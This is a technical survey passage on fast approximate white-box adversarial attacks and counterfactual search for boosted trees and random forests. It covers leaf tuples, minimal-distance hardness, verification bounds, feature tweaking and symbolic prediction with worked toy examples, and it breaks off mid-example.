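# Fast approximate white-box attacks on boosted trees and random forests

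## Tree ensembles and the smallest change that flips a prediction

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds are gradient-boosted trees and random forests. They are used mostly on tabular data, where each input is a row of values, such as a loan application or the measurements from a biopsy. Neural networks compete with them on this kind of data but have not displaced them. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a pretrained tabular model on a collection of 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner.

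An adversarial example is a changed input that the model classifies differently from the original. A white-box attack searches for one using the model's splits, thresholds and leaf values, whereas a black-box attack can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Spammers can use such a search to get past a filter, and a bank can use it to tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision. In the bank's case, the changed input is called a "counterfactual explanation", but the mathematics is nearly the same. Smaller changes are more useful in both cases. An exact solver can find the smallest change, but this may take minutes or hours on a large model. Fast attacks return a good change in milliseconds or seconds, without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

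A tree ensemble can be highly accurate and still be easy to fool. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) trained a boosted model and a random forest to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Both misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, but they were the easiest to fool of the seven models compared, which also included linear models, a small neural network and a support vector machine.

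### How the trees combine

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed number, called the threshold, and sends the input to the left or right child. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. When a value exactly equals the threshold, scikit-learn sends the input left, while XGBoost, a popular boosting library, sends it right. The examples below send such ties left.

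Boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain after summing the earlier trees' outputs. The leaves therefore hold positive or negative corrections. For two classes, a sigmoid function turns the sum of all the trees' outputs into a probability. The sigmoid is one half when the sum is zero, so the sign of the sum determines the predicted class.

A random forest trains its trees independently on random samples of the data and combines their votes. Each tree votes for a single class in hard voting, or divides its vote among the classes in soft voting. With two classes, subtracting 1/2 from each tree's vote for the positive class turns the forest into a sum whose sign gives the predicted class, as with boosted trees. Both kinds of model therefore have an ensemble score f(x), which is the sum of the leaf values that the input x reaches, one per tree. With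 more than two classes, each class has its own score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

### A three-tree example

Real ensembles have hundreds of trees, but three are enough to show most of what makes an attack hard. The example has two features, x1 and x2, and seven leaves.

| Leaf | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | x1 ≤ 3 | −1 |
| A2 | x1 > 3 and x2 ≤ 3 | −1 |
| A3 | x1 > 3 and x2 > 3 | +2 |
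| B1 | x1 ≤ 8 | −0.5 |
| B2 | x1 > 8 | +2 |
| C1 | x2 ≤ 6 | −0.5 |
| C2 | x2 > 6 | +0.5 |

The input under attack, the victim, is (2, 2). It reaches A1, B1 and C1, for a score of −1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −2, so the model classifies it as negative.

The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, a region whose sides are parallel to the axes. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to compute it. The root's box is the whole input space. Each split cuts the current box along one feature and leaves the intervals for the other features unchanged. The left child gets the part at or below the threshold, and the right child gets the rest. For example, leaf A3 has the box x1 > 3, x2 > 3, while B1's box limits only x1.

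Together, the thresholds of all three trees (3 and 8 on x1, 3 and 6 on x2) divide the plane into nine regions. No threshold crosses a region, so all inputs in it reach the same leaves and get the same score.

| | x1 ≤ 3 | 3 < x1 ≤ 8 | x1 > 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x2 > 6** | −1 | +2 | +4.5 |
| **3 < x2 ≤ 6** | −2 | +1 | +3.5 |
| **x2 ≤ 3** | −2 (victim) | −2 | +0.5 |

The usual attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the score fastest. They fail on tree ensembles because the score is a step function, so the gradient is zero inside every region and does not exist on the borders. Estimating the slope by trial also fails, because a small enough step doesn't change the score.

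Larger steps don't reliably show which changes will flip the prediction. From (2, 2), raising either x1 or x2 alone to just past 3 leaves the score at −2, but raising both brings it to +1. Raising x2 alone past 6 improves the score to −1, even though no change to x2 alone can flip the prediction.

Trained models have jumps of this kind too. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an XGBoost model on breast-biopsy data and varied one feature, the average number of concave points in the outlines of cells. As the feature rose through a tiny range, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then shot back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

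A nearby flip need not be a fault, though, since any classifier's prediction has to change somewhere. On another model, Chandra and colleagues used an existing tool to find 258 flips close to test inputs, from a sample of 2,200. In 35 cases, the training data in the same small neighbourhood had both labels, so those flips are unsurprising. In 137 cases, the nearby training data all had one label, which makes the flips much harder to defend. The other 86 had too little training data nearby to judge.

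### Leaf tuples

Since the score depends only on which leaves an input reaches, an attack can search over leaves instead of the continuous input space. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) call the list of leaves an input reaches, one per tree, a "leaf tuple". The victim's tuple is (A1, B1, C1).

A tuple is valid if at least one input reaches all its leaves, which means that their boxes have a region in common. The example's trees have three, two and two leaves, which gives 12 tuples, and eight of them are valid. (The plane has nine regions, but the lower two in the left-hand column share the victim's tuple because tree A ignores x2 when x1 is at most 3.) The tuple (A1, B2, C1) is invalid because A1 requires x1 ≤ 3 and B2 requires x1 > 8. Its leaf values add up to +0.5, so an attack that picked leaves for their values without checking validity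 would report a flip that no input can produce. Three of the four invalid tuples have positive totals.

Checking validity takes little computation. Chen and colleagues prove that a set of boxes has a common region whenever every pair of them overlaps. On a single feature, the common interval runs from the highest lower end to the lowest upper end, and those two ends belong to at most two boxes. If those boxes overlap, the common interval is not empty, and the same argument holds for every other feature. The property does not hold for shapes in general. For example, three discs can overlap pairwise and still have no point in common.

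### The closest point that flips the prediction

For a victim x, the minimal-distance problem is to

minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′, subject to sign f(x′) ≠ sign f(x).

The minimum is the minimal distance. What it means depends on the choice of d, and work on tree ensembles mostly uses four distances:

| Distance | Definition | From (2, 2) to (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features that change | 2 |
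| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 2 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.41 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 1 |

L0 suits an attacker who can change only a few features but by as much as needed, while L∞ suits one who can change every feature slightly. The distances other than L0 depend on the features' units, so Zhang and colleagues rescale every feature to the range 0 to 1 before comparing results across datasets.

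Once an attack has chosen a box, it can find the point in the box closest to the victim in time proportional to the number of features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the rule in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*. If the box allows feature i to lie between l and r, the victim's value stays the same if it is already in that interval, moves to l if it is below l, and moves to r if it is above r.

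The rule works because a box restricts each feature separately, so changing one feature as little as possible never forces a larger change in another. The rule gives the same point for all four distances, since shrinking one feature's change never increases any of them. The choice of distance matters only when the attack compares boxes.

Five regions in the example have a positive score. Applying the rule to each gives:

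| Region | Score | Change in x1 | Change in x2 | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 < x1 ≤ 8, 3 < x2 ≤ 6 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **2** | **1.41** | **1** |
| 3 < x1 ≤ 8, x2 > 6 | +2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4.12 | 4 |
| x1 > 8, x2 ≤ 3 | +0.5 | 6 | 0 | **1** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x1 > 8, 3 < x2 ≤ 6 | +3.5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6.08 | 6 |
| x1 > 8, x2 > 6 | +4.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 7.21 | 6 |

Under L1, L2 and L∞, the nearest flip is just past (3, 3). Under L0 it is just past (8, 2), because one large change to x1 counts for less than two small changes. The point (3, 3) still falls on the left side of both thresholds, so the minimal distance is a limit that no adversarial example attains. Software adds a small guard value, 0.0001 in the solver of Kantchelian and colleagues, and the difference is ignored in practice.

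Some attacks fix a distance budget and check only whether any adversarial example lies within it. For example, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, count a changed input as adversarial only if every feature moves by less than a user-chosen amount and the model classified the original correctly. A reliable check for a given budget can also be used to approximate the minimal distance by repeatedly halving the range of budgets.

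### Why the exact answer is expensive

With three trees, every region can be checked by hand. K trees with N leaves each have up to N^K leaf combinations. One digit-recognition model that Zhang and colleagues attacked has 400 trees, each up to eight levels deep, which allows up to 256 leaves per tree. The upper bound is therefore 256^400 combinations, a number with 964 digits. Most of these combinations are invalid, but listing the valid ones is also infeasible.

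Kantchelian and colleagues proved, by a reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT, that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. Solving the minimal-distance problem would also answer this question, so that problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of either problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

How hard it is depends on the shape of the model and, in one case, on the distance. Wang and colleagues collected the results for the budget question, some of them their own:

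| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
| Sum of stumps (trees with one split) | polynomial time | near-linear time | NP-complete |
| Sum of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For one tree, an attacker can find the smallest change by measuring the distance from the input to every leaf's box. For an ensemble of stumps, the difficulty depends on the norm. Each stump looks at a single feature, so a sum of stumps is a sum of one function per feature. Under L∞, each feature can change by the full budget, so the attacker can pick the worst value of each feature independently. Under L0, the attacker ranks the features by how far each can push the score toward the wrong class and changes the top few. Under L1 or L2, the features share one budget, and deciding how to divide it is the knapsack problem, which is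 NP-complete.

In deeper trees, features also interact inside each tree, as x1 and x2 do in tree A, so the easy cases no longer apply. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that the budget question stays NP-hard under L0, L1 and L2 even for "large-spread" ensembles, a restricted class meant to make such checks easier.

These are worst-case results, and the 3-SAT proof uses trees that encode a logical formula. For a trained model, the training data usually contain many inputs in the other class, so the slow part is finding the closest one. Chen and colleagues also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of features is small and fixed, but this helps little with images of 784 pixels.

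An exact solver can still be slow in the worst case and relies on good optimisation software. The standard one, from Kantchelian and colleagues, writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Some variables record the outcome of each split, and others mark the active leaf in each tree. Constraints keep the splits and leaves consistent and require the score to cross zero. The solver returns an adversarial example and guarantees that no other is closer. On the three-tree model under L2, it would return roughly (3.0001, 3.0001) and the distance 1.41.

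*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared MILP with constraint programming and Boolean logic solvers on ten datasets. Constraint programming did best overall, though a Boolean solver was faster on most random forests with hard voting.

*Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) instead does the slow computation once per model, extracting a full list of labelled boxes from a random forest and storing it in a search index. Each later query finds the exact nearest box of the other class, within milliseconds to tens of milliseconds for forests of 100 trees of depth five. This weakens the case for approximate attacks on forests of that size. Approximate attacks still have a case for large models, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially and extracting them remains the bottleneck.

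### Bounds from above and from below

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimal distance, however crude the method that found it. If (9, 2) flips the prediction, the closest flip under L1 is at most 7 away. A better attack might find a point just past (8, 2), which lowers the bound to 6, or one just past (3, 3), which lowers it to 2, but the bound can never fall below the true minimum. If an attack finds no adversarial example, one may still exist where it did not search.

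This matters for the ranking of models by Kantchelian and colleagues. They had exact minimal distances for the tree ensembles and the linear models, but only approximate attacks for the neural network and the support vector machine, so those two may be easier to fool than they appear. The finding that the trees are more fragile than the linear models is not affected, because both sets of distances are exact.

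A verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance, and each success gives a lower bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction. To stay fast, it usually allows for outputs that no real input could produce. A simple version takes the leaf most favorable to the attacker that each tree could reach within that distance and adds up the values, without checking that a single input could reach all of those leaves.

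In the example, with a budget of one changed feature, tree A can reach −1 at best, B can reach +2 and C can reach +0.5, so the verifier's total is +1.5. No input attains that total, because B's leaf needs a change to x1 and C's needs a change to x2. The true best is +0.5, which still flips the prediction, so the verifier is correct not to certify it as safe. If leaf B2 held +1 instead of +2, the verifier's total would be +0.5 and it still could not rule out a flip, but the true best would be −0.5 and no single change would work. The verifier would then report a lower bound of one feature when the true minimum is two. Chen and colleagues narrow such gaps by merging trees into groups and keeping only combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap, which takes more computation as the groups get larger.

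The exact minimal distance lies between the lower bound and the distance found by an attack. For a boosted model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues report an average lower bound of 0.011 under L∞, an exact minimal distance of 0.014, and 0.029 for their own attack. When the exact value can't be computed, only the range between the bounds is known. MILP and constraint-programming solvers produce such a range as they run. The best adversarial example so far gives the upper bound, and the solver also maintains a lower bound on the distance of any example not yet found. The solver has the exact answer when the two bounds are equal.

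The optimality ratio is the average distance an attack finds divided by the average minimal distance, so 1 is perfect. On the MNIST model the ratio is 0.029 / 0.014, or about 2.07. The comparison is not exact, because the solver is so slow on this model that the average minimal distance covers only 50 images, while the attack's average covers 500.

Averaging can also hide an attack's poor results on individual inputs. Suppose two inputs have minimal distances of 1 and 10, and an attack finds distances of 3 and 10. The optimality ratio is 13/11, or 1.18, although the change to the first input is three times as large as necessary. If an attack sometimes returns nothing, the average leaves out those inputs, so the ratio means little without the failure rate.

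## Moving an input to a nearby leaf of another class

The minimal distance is easy to compute exactly on a single tree. An early white-box attack on decision trees approximated it instead, so we can measure how far the attack's distances exceed the minimum before turning to models with many trees.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, were studying whether adversarial examples made for one kind of model also fool other kinds. To include decision trees, they needed an attack that works without gradients, and they knew of no earlier one. Theirs uses only the structure of the tree:

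1. Find the leaf that the input reaches.
2. Go up to that leaf's parent and look in the parent's other branch for a leaf of a different class.
3. If there is none, go up another level and look in the other branch there, and keep climbing until one turns up.
4. Follow the path down to the new leaf and change the input so that it passes every test on the way.

The two leaves share every split above the point where their paths diverge, so the attack usually needs to change only a few features. On images of handwritten digits, the average change had an L1 size of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on other kinds of model. This gap is weak evidence about which models are more fragile, because Papernot and colleagues chose the strength of the other attacks. Their tree attack has no strength setting and does not try to minimise the change.

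The published pseudocode has an error. Its loop is meant to climb the tree until the model misclassifies the changed input, but the code changes the input only after the loop ends, so this condition can never stop the loop. To run the attack, readers can use the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks and defences, whose version follows the pseudocode "and communication with the authors".

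The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's `DecisionTreeAttack` accepts only a trained scikit-learn decision tree, not a scikit-learn random forest or the XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models that the toolbox otherwise supports. The toolbox also offers black-box attacks that need only a model's predicted class. The tree attack pushes a feature past a threshold by a set offset, 0.001 by default. The toolbox's tutorial, *ART decision tree classifier attack*, runs it on small digit images and notes that often only one or two features change. The user can also choose the class that the tree should predict, which may require a larger change.

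### Close in the tree, far away in the input space

The attack prefers leaves that are close in the tree, and these can be far from the input. Take a single tree with three leaves and the same victim as before, (2, 2):

| Leaf | Condition | Class | Closest point to (2, 2) | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 9 | negative | (2, 2) | 0 |
| D2 | x1 ≤ 3 and x2 > 9 | positive | just past (2, 9) | 7 |
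| D3 | x1 > 3 | positive | just past (3, 2) | 1 |

The victim reaches D1. D2 has the same parent, so the attack finds it first and raises x2 by 7. It never checks D3, which is on the other side of the root and needs a change of only 1. The error has no upper limit, because it grows with the threshold on x2. If that threshold were 900 instead of 9, the attack would return a change of 898, and the minimum would still be 1.

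Position in the tree reflects the order in which the training algorithm chose its splits. The algorithm chooses the split that best separates the training data, regardless of how far any particular input is from the threshold. An input just below the root's threshold needs only a small change to cross into the other half of the tree. A second source of error is that the neighbouring branch may contain several leaves of another class, and the attack does not look for the closest one.

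The exact method for one tree compares the distances to the leaves' boxes and returns the point in D3. Chen and colleagues show that computing all the boxes first takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Computing the distances while walking down the tree takes time proportional to the number of nodes alone, since each split affects only one feature's part of the distance. This saves almost no time on a tree five levels deep, which has at most 32 leaves.

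Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues compared the two methods and a black-box attack on nine two-class datasets in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2020). They scaled every feature to the range 0 to 1, limited the trees to depth five, and averaged the L∞ distance over 100 correctly classified inputs per dataset. For the three image tasks, they first compressed the images to 25 features. The last column gives the optimality ratio of the Papernot attack.

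| Dataset | Features | Papernot attack | Black-box attack | Exact minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfmoon | 2 | 0.098 | 0.148 | 0.085 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, 1 vs 7 | 25 | 0.219 | 0.171 | 0.123 | 1.78 |
| cancer | 10 | 0.459 | 0.334 | 0.255 | 1.80 |
| australian | 14 | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.070 | 2.00 |
| fourclass | 2 | 0.288 | 0.197 | 0.137 | 2.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 vs 5 | 25 | 0.262 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 2.28 |
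| Fashion-MNIST, 0 vs 6 | 25 | 0.189 | 0.134 | 0.079 | 2.39 |
| diabetes | 8 | 0.237 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 2.79 |
| covtype | 54 | 0.254 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 4.98 |

The typical change is about twice the minimum needed, and on covtype it is five times the minimum. The black-box attack came closer to the minimum on eight of the nine datasets even though it only queries the tree, but on australian the difference is negligible. The number of features does not explain why the ratio to the minimum varies across datasets, since halfmoon and fourclass have two features each and very different ratios.

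The Papernot attack tends to change a few features by a lot, so L∞ is an unfavourable measure for it, and it would probably look better under L0. But the exact method is just as fast under L0, so there is little reason to use the Papernot attack on a single tree if the size of the change matters.

### What breaks with many trees

An adversarial example that fools one tree may not fool another trained for the same task. Papernot and colleagues trained five trees on separate sets of 10,000 digit images and tested each tree on the adversarial examples made for the others. The examples transferred less reliably between trees than between logistic regression models, where more than 94% transferred. This is to be expected if the attack moves a feature barely past one tree's threshold, because the other trees may have no threshold there.

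Changing one tree's prediction may also not be enough to change the ensemble's. In the three-tree example, moving the input from C1 to C2 raises the score only to −1.

Moving the input to a new leaf in one tree can also change its leaf in other trees. To reach B2, x1 has to rise above 8, which also takes it past tree A's threshold at 3 and moves the input from A1 to A2. Both leaves hold −1, so tree A's output stays the same and the score becomes +0.5. If A2 held −2, the score would be −0.5 and the attack would fail even though the input had reached B2.

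Two changes that each make one tree misclassify an input can cancel out when added together. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that vote by majority. The input has x1 = 11, and the attacker can change x1 by at most 2. Lowering x1 past 10 makes the first tree wrong, raising it past 12 makes the second wrong, and the third tree's threshold of 17 is out of reach. Adding the two successful changes, −2 and +2, gives back the original input. No allowed value of x1 makes two trees wrong at once, so the majority is always right.

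Such conflicts cannot occur if the ensemble has the "large-spread" property, meaning that for every feature, the thresholds in different trees are more than twice the distance budget apart. A feature can then cross a threshold in only one tree, so changes that make different trees misclassify the input involve different features. An attacker can combine these changes as long as the total stays within the budget. For majority voting, Calzavara and colleagues use this property to answer the budget question in polynomial time. Ordinary training doesn't space thresholds this way, so they train a normal forest and then prune it, which loses some accuracy.

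### Feature tweaking: try every leaf, then ask the whole ensemble

For ordinary ensembles, an attack can still generate changes one tree at a time, as long as it checks each one on the full model. Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017) did this in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* to explain predictions. They wanted to tell advertisers how to improve an ad that a random forest had rated as low quality.

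Feature tweaking searches every tree that votes for the unwanted class. For each path in these trees that ends in a leaf of the wanted class, it builds a modified copy of the input that follows that path. It then runs each copy through the whole ensemble and discards those that leave the overall prediction the same. It returns the remaining copy with the smallest change, according to a measure the user chooses.

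In the three-tree example, the leaves with positive values can stand in for leaves of the wanted class. All three trees start out negative, so there are three candidates:

| Target leaf | Changed input (just past) | Ensemble score | Kept? | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | (3, 3) | +1 | yes | 2 |
| B2 | (8, 2) | +0.5 | yes | 6 |
| C2 | (2, 6) | −1 | no | 4 |

The method returns the point just past (3, 3), which is the true minimum under L1, L2 and L∞. If distance is measured by the number of changed features, it returns the point just past (8, 2), which is also the true minimum.

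Feature tweaking does worse when the closest flip requires reaching new leaves in two trees at once. Suppose leaf A3 held +0.5 instead of +2. The first candidate's score would drop to −0.5, and only the candidate for B2, at an L1 distance of 6, would still flip the class. The closest flip would be just past (3, 6), at a distance of 5, where the input reaches both A3 and C2 and scores +0.5. Feature tweaking never tries this point, because it builds each candidate to reach a single leaf, and neither A3 nor C2 requires both changes. If B2 also held +1 instead of +2, all three candidates would fail and the method would return nothing, although the flip just past (3, 6) would still exist.

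In exchange, the search is short, because an ensemble of K trees with N leaves each gives at most K × N candidates, out of up to N^K leaf combinations. Each candidate needs one pass through all K trees, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of trees. The candidates are independent, so the work is easy to spread over several processors.

Tolomei and colleagues describe their algorithm as exact, but it is exact only over its own list of candidates. The list itself has a flaw. For each test on a path, with threshold θ on feature i and a small tolerance ε, their formula sets

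x′ᵢ = θ − ε if the test is xᵢ ≤ θ, and x′ᵢ = θ + ε if the test is xᵢ > θ.

The formula moves a feature right next to a test's threshold even when the input already passes that test. To reach leaf D2 in the single tree above, only x2 has to change, but the formula also moves x1 from 2 to just under 3, which raises the L1 distance from 7 to 8.

This probably explains a result in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021), which ran the original feature-tweaking code on a single ordinary tree and found larger distances than an exact method did. Tolomei and colleagues had said the problem could be solved optimally for a single tree. The fix is to use the closest point in the leaf's box. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes the algorithm this way, computing the best change for each target leaf, and uses it because it is fast and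 can handle extra constraints on which changes are realistic.

### How often feature tweaking finds anything

Tolomei and colleagues tested the method on a forest of 1,000 trees, up to 16 levels deep, trained on data from 1,500 Yahoo ads with 45 features. An ad counted as high quality if people spent more than about 62.5 seconds on its landing page on average. The share of low-quality ads for which the method found a change depended on ε, measured in standard deviations of each feature:

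| ε | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads with a change found | 58.5% | 64.2% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 63.2% |

Even at its best setting, the method found no successful change for more than a fifth of the ads. Some of these ads may have had no solution, because the method could not alter features such as an ad's past performance. Without an exact solver's answers, we cannot tell how many of the failures were due to the search, or how much larger the successful changes were than the minimum.

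A larger ε moves the input further past each threshold, so it probably crosses more thresholds in other trees and changes more votes, which would explain why the success rate rises at first. At ε = 1, the input may overshoot the box it was meant to enter. Raising ε to find more adversarial examples also generally puts them farther from the original input.

The advertising experts who reviewed the suggestions rated 57.3% of them helpful. That rating depends on the forest being right about what makes an ad good, whereas an attacker only needs to flip the prediction.

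*FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019) replaces every split with a smooth sigmoid, which gives the model a usable gradient, and follows that gradient while checking the original model's prediction. It found a change for every input, and its changes were significantly smaller than those of earlier methods for tree ensembles, including feature tweaking. Feature tweaking is still a common baseline, and Khouna and colleagues included it in their 2026 comparison. Its main limitation is that each candidate is aimed at a leaf in one tree, without considering how the change affects the other trees.

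## Changing the single best feature: symbolic prediction and greedy flipping

Unlike feature tweaking, the fast attack of Kantchelian and colleagues changes one feature at a time, and before each change it adds up the effect on every tree. It tries to minimise the L0 distance, the number of changed features. For a victim with a negative score, the procedure, known as coordinate descent, is:

1. Among all inputs that differ from the current one in a single feature, find the one with the highest ensemble score.
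2. Move to that input.
3. Stop if the score is no longer negative. Otherwise, repeat from step 1.

For a victim with a positive score, the attack looks for the lowest score instead.

Almost all the work is in step 1. The score changes only at thresholds, so the attack needs to try only one value in each interval between neighbouring thresholds. In the three-tree example, x1 can move to between 3 and 8 or above 8, and x2 can move to between 3 and 6 or above 6, which gives four candidates. Other kinds of model have no such list, so when Kantchelian and colleagues used the same kind of loop to attack a neural network and a support vector machine under L0, they had to search a grid of values at each step.

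### Going through each tree once

Running every candidate through every tree repeats a lot of work, because most trees give the same output for most candidates. Symbolic prediction instead goes through each tree once and lists every leaf the input could reach if one feature changed. The name comes from symbolic execution, which analyses a program by running it on unknown values and tracking the conditions they must meet.

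The unknown here is the changed input. The algorithm carries a description of it down the tree, consisting of the feature that has changed, if any, and the interval of values that this feature may take. At each split, it looks at both children. What it does for a child depends on the feature that the split tests:

- If that feature has already changed, the algorithm narrows its interval to the values that lead to this child, and drops the branch if none remain.
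- If that feature has not changed and its current value leads to this child, the algorithm continues without a new change.
- If its current value leads to the other child and no feature has changed yet, the algorithm marks this feature as changed and notes the interval it needs.
- If its current value leads to the other child and a different feature has already changed, the algorithm drops the branch, because reaching it takes two changes.

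The interval must also satisfy earlier tests on the same feature. If the path already requires x1 ≤ 9 and the next branch requires x1 > 5, the interval runs from 5 to 9.

At each leaf that requires a change, the algorithm records the feature, its interval and the score change, which is the new leaf's value minus the value of the tree's current leaf. From the victim (2, 2), the three trees give:

| Leaf | Changed feature | Interval | Score change |
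|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | x1 | above 3 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| A3 | x1 and x2 | dropped | |
| B2 | x1 | above 8 | +2 − (−0.5) = +2.5 |
| C2 | x2 | above 6 | +0.5 − (−0.5) = +1 |

A1, B1 and C1 are the current leaves, so they need no record.

The last stage combines the records from all the trees. For each feature, the algorithm sorts the interval endpoints and sweeps through them from lowest to highest, keeping a running total. It adds a record's score change where the interval begins and subtracts it where the interval ends. A tree with no record at some value keeps its current output there, so the running total is exactly the change in the ensemble score.

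For x1, the total is 0 above 3 and +2.5 above 8. For x2, it is +1 above 6. The best choice is therefore to move x1 just past 8, which raises the score from −2 to +0.5 and flips the class in one step.

This is the minimum under L0, but the point's L∞ distance is 6, compared with a minimum of 1, and its L1 distance is three times the minimum.

Ranking single changes by gain per unit would not fix this. The search would still move x1 past 8, which gains 2.5 for a change of 6, or about 0.42 per unit. Moving x2 past 6 gains 0.25 per unit, and moving x1 just past 3 gains nothing. The search would miss the nearby flip past (3, 3) because reaching leaf A3 takes two changes, and symbolic prediction drops that branch.

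### When one change is not enough

Coordinate descent can find flips that feature tweaking misses. In the version of the example where A3 holds +0.5 and B2 holds +1, feature tweaking returns nothing, but coordinate descent flips the prediction in two steps.

From (2, 2), moving x1 past 8 now gains 1.5 and moving x2 past 6 gains 1. The attack moves x1, and the score rises from −2 to −0.5. It then runs symbolic prediction again from the new input, which reaches A2, B2 and C1. Combining the new records gives:

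| Next change | Score change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| x1 back to 8 or below | −1.5 | −2 |
| x2 to between 3 and 6 | +1.5 | +1 |
| x2 above 6 | +2.5 | +2 |

Reaching leaf A3 required two changes from the original input, but it requires only one now that x1 is above 3. The attack moves x2 past 6 and stops with two changed features. No single change flips the prediction in this version, so two is the minimum.

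The resulting change, to just past (8, 6), is larger than necessary under the other distances. The attack takes the largest available gain in score even when a smaller one would flip the class, and it never revisits earlier changes. Moving each feature as far back towards its original value as possible without undoing the flip would shrink the change with little extra computation.

The result depends on the order, though. Moving x1 back first gives a point just past (3, 6), at an L1 distance of 5, which is the minimum. Moving x2 back first gives a point just past (8, 3), at a distance of 7, and x1 then can't move back without undoing the flip.

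### How much work symbolic prediction saves

Let |T| be the number of trees and |f| the total number of splits in the model. Kantchelian and colleagues compare symbolic prediction with a brute-force search that runs each candidate through the whole ensemble.

There are about as many candidates as splits. Each candidate passes through |T| trees, and in a balanced tree the path from root to leaf has length about log(|f|/|T|). One brute-force step therefore takes time proportional to |f||T| log(|f|/|T|). Symbolic prediction visits each node at most once and then sorts the records, which takes time proportional to |f| log |f|.

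A tree of depth 4 has up to 15 splits, so 1,000 such trees have about 15,000. Putting this and two other sizes into the formulas, with logarithms to base 2, gives:

| Trees of depth 4 | Splits | Brute force | Symbolic prediction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 590,000 | 16,000 | 37-fold |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 59 million | 210,000 | 280-fold |
| 10,000 | 150,000 | 5.9 billion | 2.6 million | 2,300-fold |

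These numbers show how the costs grow. They are not measured running times, because the formulas leave out constant factors.

Symbolic prediction is faster than brute force by a factor of roughly the number of trees, divided by a ratio of logarithms. Kantchelian and colleagues call this an "exponential improvement", which is wrong in the usual sense of the term. An exponential improvement would replace a running time that grows like 2^n with one that grows like n, but both running times here are polynomial. When the number of trees grows tenfold, the running time of brute force grows a hundredfold and that of symbolic prediction grows about thirteenfold.

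A more efficient brute-force search would also narrow the gap. Changing one feature affects only the trees that test it, so the search can reuse the other trees' outputs from the previous step. If 15,000 splits were spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit image, each pixel would appear in at most about 19 trees, and the search would need about five times as many steps as symbolic prediction. Trained models use some pixels far more than others, so symbolic prediction's real advantage over this search is probably larger than fivefold, but it could still be much smaller than 280-fold.

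Kantchelian and colleagues used a coarser method in an early draft of their paper. It tried 18 fixed step sizes for each pixel, from 1/256 to 1 in either direction, on a scale where 0 is one end of the grey range and 1 is the other. For each step size, the method followed the input's path through every tree. At each split on the path, it checked whether adding the step to the tested pixel would send the input the other way. If so, it followed the new path to its leaf and credited the difference in leaf values to that pixel. (The draft's pseudocode adds the two leaf values, although the text correctly calls for their difference.)

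With n features and trees of depth J, this takes time proportional to |T|J² + n for each step size. For the digit model, that is about 17,000 operations per step size, or 300,000 for all 18. By these rough counts, symbolic prediction takes about as many operations, and it covers every possible value.

Fixed steps can miss useful changes. Suppose a pixel at 0.1 has to land between 0.4 and 0.55 to raise the score. A step of 1/4 takes it to 0.35 and a step of 1/2 takes it to 0.6, so a search limited to those steps misses the interval. Symbolic prediction computes the interval directly from the trees' thresholds.

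### Where the best single change misleads

Choosing the best change at each step is optimal for an ensemble of stumps, because the features do not interact. Coordinate descent then changes features in order of their individual effects, like the exact L0 method of Wang and colleagues.

In deeper trees, it can change many more features than necessary. Suppose the victim's score is −5.5 and the model contains:

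- ten stumps, each on a different feature, where changing the feature adds 0.6 to the score;
- one deeper tree on two further features, where changing either feature alone adds 0.5 and changing both adds 6.

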